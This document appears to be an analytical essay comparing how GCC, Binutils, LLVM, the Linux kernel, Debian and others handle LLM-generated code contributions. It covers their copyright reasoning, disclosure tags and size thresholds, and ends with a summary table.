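Rich Felker gave a fuller copyright argument when he proposed a ban for musl, a C library, in October 2024. He wrote that people can't license the generated patches they submit, because the patches have no clear authorship and come from models built on other people's copyrighted work without licence or attribution. He raised both of Wakely's worries, though musl uses the permissive MIT licence and has no copyleft to protect.

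A complete ban is easy to explain, and maintainers never have to count lines. But it excludes changes that copyright doesn't cover. Felker conceded that most musl patches are so small that copyright may not apply to them. He still wanted to refuse them, because reviewing code that the submitter didn't write and can't vouch for wastes the reviewers' time. That is reasonable, but a project concerned only with copyright gains nothing by refusing a generated spelling correction.

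### Declining only what is legally significant

GNU Binutils, whose policy GCC developers considered as a model, doesn't accept LLM-generated patches because their copyright status is still unclear. GCC's page doesn't include this reason. Like GCC, Binutils makes an exception for changes that aren't legally significant. Its examples are spelling corrections and small formatting cleanups, which suggests that its maintainers may be less willing than GCC's to accept a 14-line generated fix.

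GCC exempts tests from its rule, while binutils applies its rule to test suites and documentation too. The binutils rule is more consistent if the concern is copyright, but GCC's exception is more practical.

Binutils also has a clearer rule than GCC's on derived code. A contributor may use an LLM for inspiration or help, and the test is whether its output "eventually makes it into the patch". If a developer reads a generated 60-line fix, closes the window and writes a new one from scratch, Binutils would probably accept the new fix as long as it contains none of the generated text. Under GCC's rule, a maintainer would still have to ask whether the new fix derives from the generated one.

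Binutils uses a "Generated-By:" line to label small generated changes. GNU Binutils' *Add a position statement about LLM generated content* requires this line, but the project's wiki page only encourages it. The maintainers want the line mainly so that labelling will already be a habit if they ever start accepting longer generated patches.

This approach allows small fixes and keeps out most code whose copyright status is uncertain. A project also loses useful long patches, including some whose contributors did enough of the work to own them, and maintainers must judge what counts as significant.

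### LLVM and the permissive licences

LLVM, GCC's main free competitor, lets contributors use whatever tools they like. Its policy, which was in its source code by February 2026, requires contributors to read and review all LLM-generated code before asking anyone else to, and to be able to answer questions about it. The contributor "is always the author and is fully accountable". This makes the contributor answerable for the code, but a project policy can't make anyone an author under copyright law.

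The policy grew out of *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, a draft that a developer called Reid posted in late 2025. It encouraged contributors to disclose substantial AI use, for instance with an "Assisted-by:" line, and advised newcomers to keep their first patches below 150 added lines, not counting tests. Reid called that number "completely arbitrary". It exists to save reviewers' time and, unlike GCC's 15-line threshold, has nothing to do with copyright.

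The draft's copyright clause made contributors responsible for having the right to submit their code, which "typically" meant that they, their employer or their collaborators held the copyright. Under the clause, regenerating copyrighted material with an AI tool didn't remove the copyright, and LLVM would remove any offending code. Read literally, the clause is a poor fit for code that has no copyright holder, but the word "typically" leaves room for it.

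One participant wanted a complete ban instead, partly because neither the contributor nor the reviewer can tell whether a generated patch has licensing problems. People can copy code too, this developer wrote, but in decades of experience they have not done it as easily as AI tools have. Wakely made nearly the same objection a few months later.

The developer who wrote LLVM's original copyright clause was much less worried. In *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality*, a discussion from autumn 2025, they called the copyright part of the policy "somewhat obsolete". It dated from a time when LLMs reproduced comments from the video game Doom's source code. Most LLMs now use checkers that block obvious copying, so the developer thought the point was "kind of moot" and left the deeper questions to lawyers.

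That view looks too optimistic now, though it was understandable in 2025. In their 2026 test, Ding and colleagues found that the output of some of the newest models overlapped heavily with existing programs, and checkers can miss copies that aren't exact. The developer's other point is sounder, that the most important part of such a clause is what the project will do when somebody finds copied code. LLVM will remove it.

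LLVM has less reason than GCC to worry about unowned code, because its licence already lets companies build closed compilers from LLVM. A company that takes an unowned function gains little beyond freedom from conditions such as keeping the notices. Those conditions have some value, though. Felker pointed out that even the MIT licence requires attribution, and that people can't comply when a model reproduces musl's code without its notice.

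A permissively licensed project can be worse off than GCC when a model copies existing code. Suppose a model reproduces forty lines of GCC's code. Those lines would usually already be under the right licence in a patch to GCC, but in a patch to LLVM they would bring in GPLv3's conditions. LLVM's developers have chosen not to impose those conditions on their users, so they would have to remove the code. The Software Freedom Conservancy also thinks that people who release software under non-copyleft licences have more to worry about, since every widely used LLM has apparently trained on a lot of copyleft code.

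A permissive licence therefore gives a project good reason to worry less about code that nobody owns, but not about copying. A copyleft project that adopted LLVM's policy would take on a risk from unowned code that LLVM mostly doesn't have.

### The Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is the strongest evidence against the view that copyleft requires a rule like GCC's. Companies have often violated the kernel's licence, version 2 of the GPL, yet the kernel accepts AI-assisted code of any length.

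The Linux kernel's rule came out of a meeting of maintainers in late 2025, where Sasha Levin pushed for a written consensus. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the maintainers agreed that a person must answer for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions weren't welcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. The resulting document appeared with Linux 7.0.

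A July patch, *coding-assistants* (2026), shortened the Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" disclosure tag from the model's name and version to little more than "LLM". That month, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, opposed removing the tag altogether, writing in the thread with Stoakes that it was already useful for many patches in his areas. Linuxiac reports that by October he supported removing it. By 5 November, the Linux kernel page no longer mentioned the tag.

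Under the Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, contributors should disclose in cover letters and changelogs which tools they used, which parts those tools affected and how they tested the result. If most of the code came from a few short prompts, they should include the prompts. The guidelines apply to a file that an LLM generated and a person then cleaned up by hand, but GCC would decline such a file if it were long enough. They exempt trivial help such as completing a variable name, a case that GCC's policy leaves open.

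These notes are more informative than a tag, but free text is harder to search, so developers will have more trouble finding generated code later.

Neither of the Linux kernel's two pages discusses who owns generated code. They require code to be compatible with GPLv2, and code that nobody owns easily meets that requirement because nobody can object to its use. The kernel documentation also notes that the DCO has covered many tool-generated contributions, and gives Coccinelle as an example. But Coccinelle changes many files by following a script that a person normally writes, whereas a one-line prompt leaves much more of the result to the LLM.

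Linus Torvalds made a similar comparison in October. Linuxiac reports that he rejected rules against particular tools and sarcastically suggested banning compilers, so that developers would have to write assembly code to prove they understood their programs. This is a fair answer to people who judge developers' competence by their tools. It doesn't address copyright, because a compiler translates expression the programmer wrote, while an LLM supplies new expression.

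The kernel has some protection that its pages don't mention. A company that ships Linux needs millions of lines that people wrote, and it can't lawfully distribute those without following GPLv2. A generated driver is also hard to reuse elsewhere because it depends on the kernel's internal functions, though a generated sorting or compression routine would be much easier to reuse. But the kernel has thousands of copyright owners and no equivalent of the FSF, so enforcement often falls to individuals, who may have to prove which lines they wrote, as Hellwig had to.

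LPAR, the blog that criticised the end of the tag, suggests that kernel developers already understand that companies will be able to make closed versions of Linux. It cites an LWN report that some of them worry about companies "maintaining private kernels with LLM help". But GPLv2 has always allowed companies to keep a modified kernel private if they don't distribute it. These developers may only be worried that LLMs make it easier to maintain private changes than to contribute them, which would be a problem for Linux even if every line were under copyright.

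The Linux kernel is good evidence that a large copyleft project can work with generated code from day to day. No court has yet considered the result, however, so the kernel is weak evidence that GCC is too cautious about enforcement. The kernel also leaves more room for caution than its reputation suggests, because each maintainer may refuse a generated patch outright. GCC could give its maintainers the same choice, which would let those of its runtime libraries, for instance, keep a stricter rule than everyone else.

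### Debian's vote

Debian, another Linux distribution, held the most thorough public debate. In February 2026, Lucas circulated a draft that would allow AI-assisted work (*General Resolution on AI-Assisted Contributions*, 2026). By August there were eight proposals, which all appear in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026).

Debian mostly packages software that other people develop, so a strict rule on derived code could force it to drop important packages. Thorsten Glaser proposed that anything made with a generative model could be no freer than the model itself. Someone replied on Debian's mailing list that this would ban the Linux kernel, the Python interpreter and LLVM, as well as everything that depends on them. The full ban on the August ballot therefore covered only Debian's own work, much as GCC exempts the libraries it imports.

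The ban's supporters made a copyright argument that doesn't depend on copyleft. Debian requires clear copyright and licensing for everything it includes, and rejects human-written software that lacks them. The supporters saw no reason to make an exception for LLM output.

Voters ranked the options, and Debian counted 425 votes. The ban needed a three-to-one majority because it would have changed Debian's founding Social Contract, but only 144 voters preferred it to "none of the above", while 257 did not. Another option, modelled partly on GCC's policy, disallowed AI output but let contributors use AI for research and analysis. It beat "none of the above" by 213 to 192 but lost to the winning option by 251 to 139. It had no exception for short changes and was based mainly on trust between contributors, so the result doesn't show what voters thought of GCC's copyright concerns.

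Debian's winning option, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", holds AI-assisted work to the same standards as any other. Debian encourages contributors to disclose AI use but doesn't require it, and takes no position on whether anyone can own LLM output. Contributors should avoid material "whose legal status they cannot reasonably justify". Nussbaum's option, which expected people to disclose significant AI use, lost to the winning option by 203 to 148.

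This rule doesn't penalise honest contributors, and Debian won't have to rewrite it whenever a court rules on AI. But it leaves individual volunteers to answer a question that lawyers can't settle. One volunteer may decide they can't justify the legal status of any generated code, while another uploads 500 lines of it, and both can say they followed the rule. Because the rule doesn't require disclosure, Debian would also struggle to find the code later. These problems matter less for Debian than for GCC, because Debian's own packaging scripts are mostly short and functional, and a company has little reason to turn them into a closed product.

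### Advice to contributors

The Software Freedom Conservancy's *LLM-Backed Generative AI Recommendations Published By SFC* (2026) announced fourteen recommendations published on 18 June, six weeks before GCC's policy. The Conservancy calls them best practices, not requirements.

The Software Freedom Conservancy asks contributors to record in the commit log, in machine-readable form, which AI system and version they used and briefly how it helped. It also asks them to save their prompts and notes and archive them as if they were part of the "Corresponding Source", the GPL's term for the source code that a distributor must provide. The Conservancy wants these records for posterity, but they could also help show what a person wrote if ownership were disputed. The drawback is that a long session with a coding agent can produce far more text than the patch.

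Contributors should spend substantial time reviewing generated code and understand it in depth. They shouldn't submit unreviewed output unless a project has set aside a place for it. They should avoid relying on LLMs so heavily that their own skills decline.

GCC agrees with much of this. It wants disclosure in the commit message and a human who understands the patch, and like the Conservancy, it asks people to treat those who break the rule kindly. But GCC accepts a far less detailed tag and doesn't ask anyone to keep prompts. They differ more over whether to take the code at all. The Conservancy supports projects that refuse it, yet considers even proprietary LLMs an acceptable compromise when they can massively speed up improvements to free software. A copyleft project following its advice could reasonably choose either GCC's rule or the kernel's.

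FSFE's article of 25 August is more relevant to what contributors may claim. If nobody can attach licence terms to uncopyrightable code, contributors shouldn't claim the right to license a file that an LLM wrote alone. FSFE discusses hiding AI use together with copyfraud, the practice of claiming a copyright that doesn't exist. A contributor who claims copyright in partly generated work may have to show that their input was significant, so FSFE's analysis supports the Conservancy's advice to keep records.

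FSFE is closer to Wakely on what a project loses when code has no owner. But its reasoning doesn't require a ban, since a project can decide that some code is worth having even when it knows its licence won't protect that code.

| Project | Disclosure | Size threshold | Derived code | Who signs | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | "Assisted-by" tag required | About 15 lines, with an exception for tests | Declined above the threshold | A human, under the DCO or FSF assignment | None on the policy page |
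| GNU Binutils | "Generated-By" line on small changes, required in one version and encouraged in another | Legally insignificant changes allowed, no exception for tests | Declined if LLM output remains in the patch | A human, under the DCO or FSF assignment | Unclear copyright status |
| Gentoo | Not applicable | None | Declined | Not part of the rule | Copyright, ethics and quality |
| Linux kernel | Expected in cover letters and changelogs, with no set tag | None for acceptance; trivial help needs no disclosure | Accepted, with disclosure | A human, under the DCO | Disclosure helps reviewers use limited time well |
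| LLVM | Encouraged in the 2025 draft | None; newcomers should start small | Accepted after human review | The contributor answers for it as author | Good tools are welcome, but reviewers' time is scarce |
| Debian | Encouraged, not required | None; bulk changes need prior discussion | No special rule | The contributor answers for it | AI can save volunteers time; legal questions left open |
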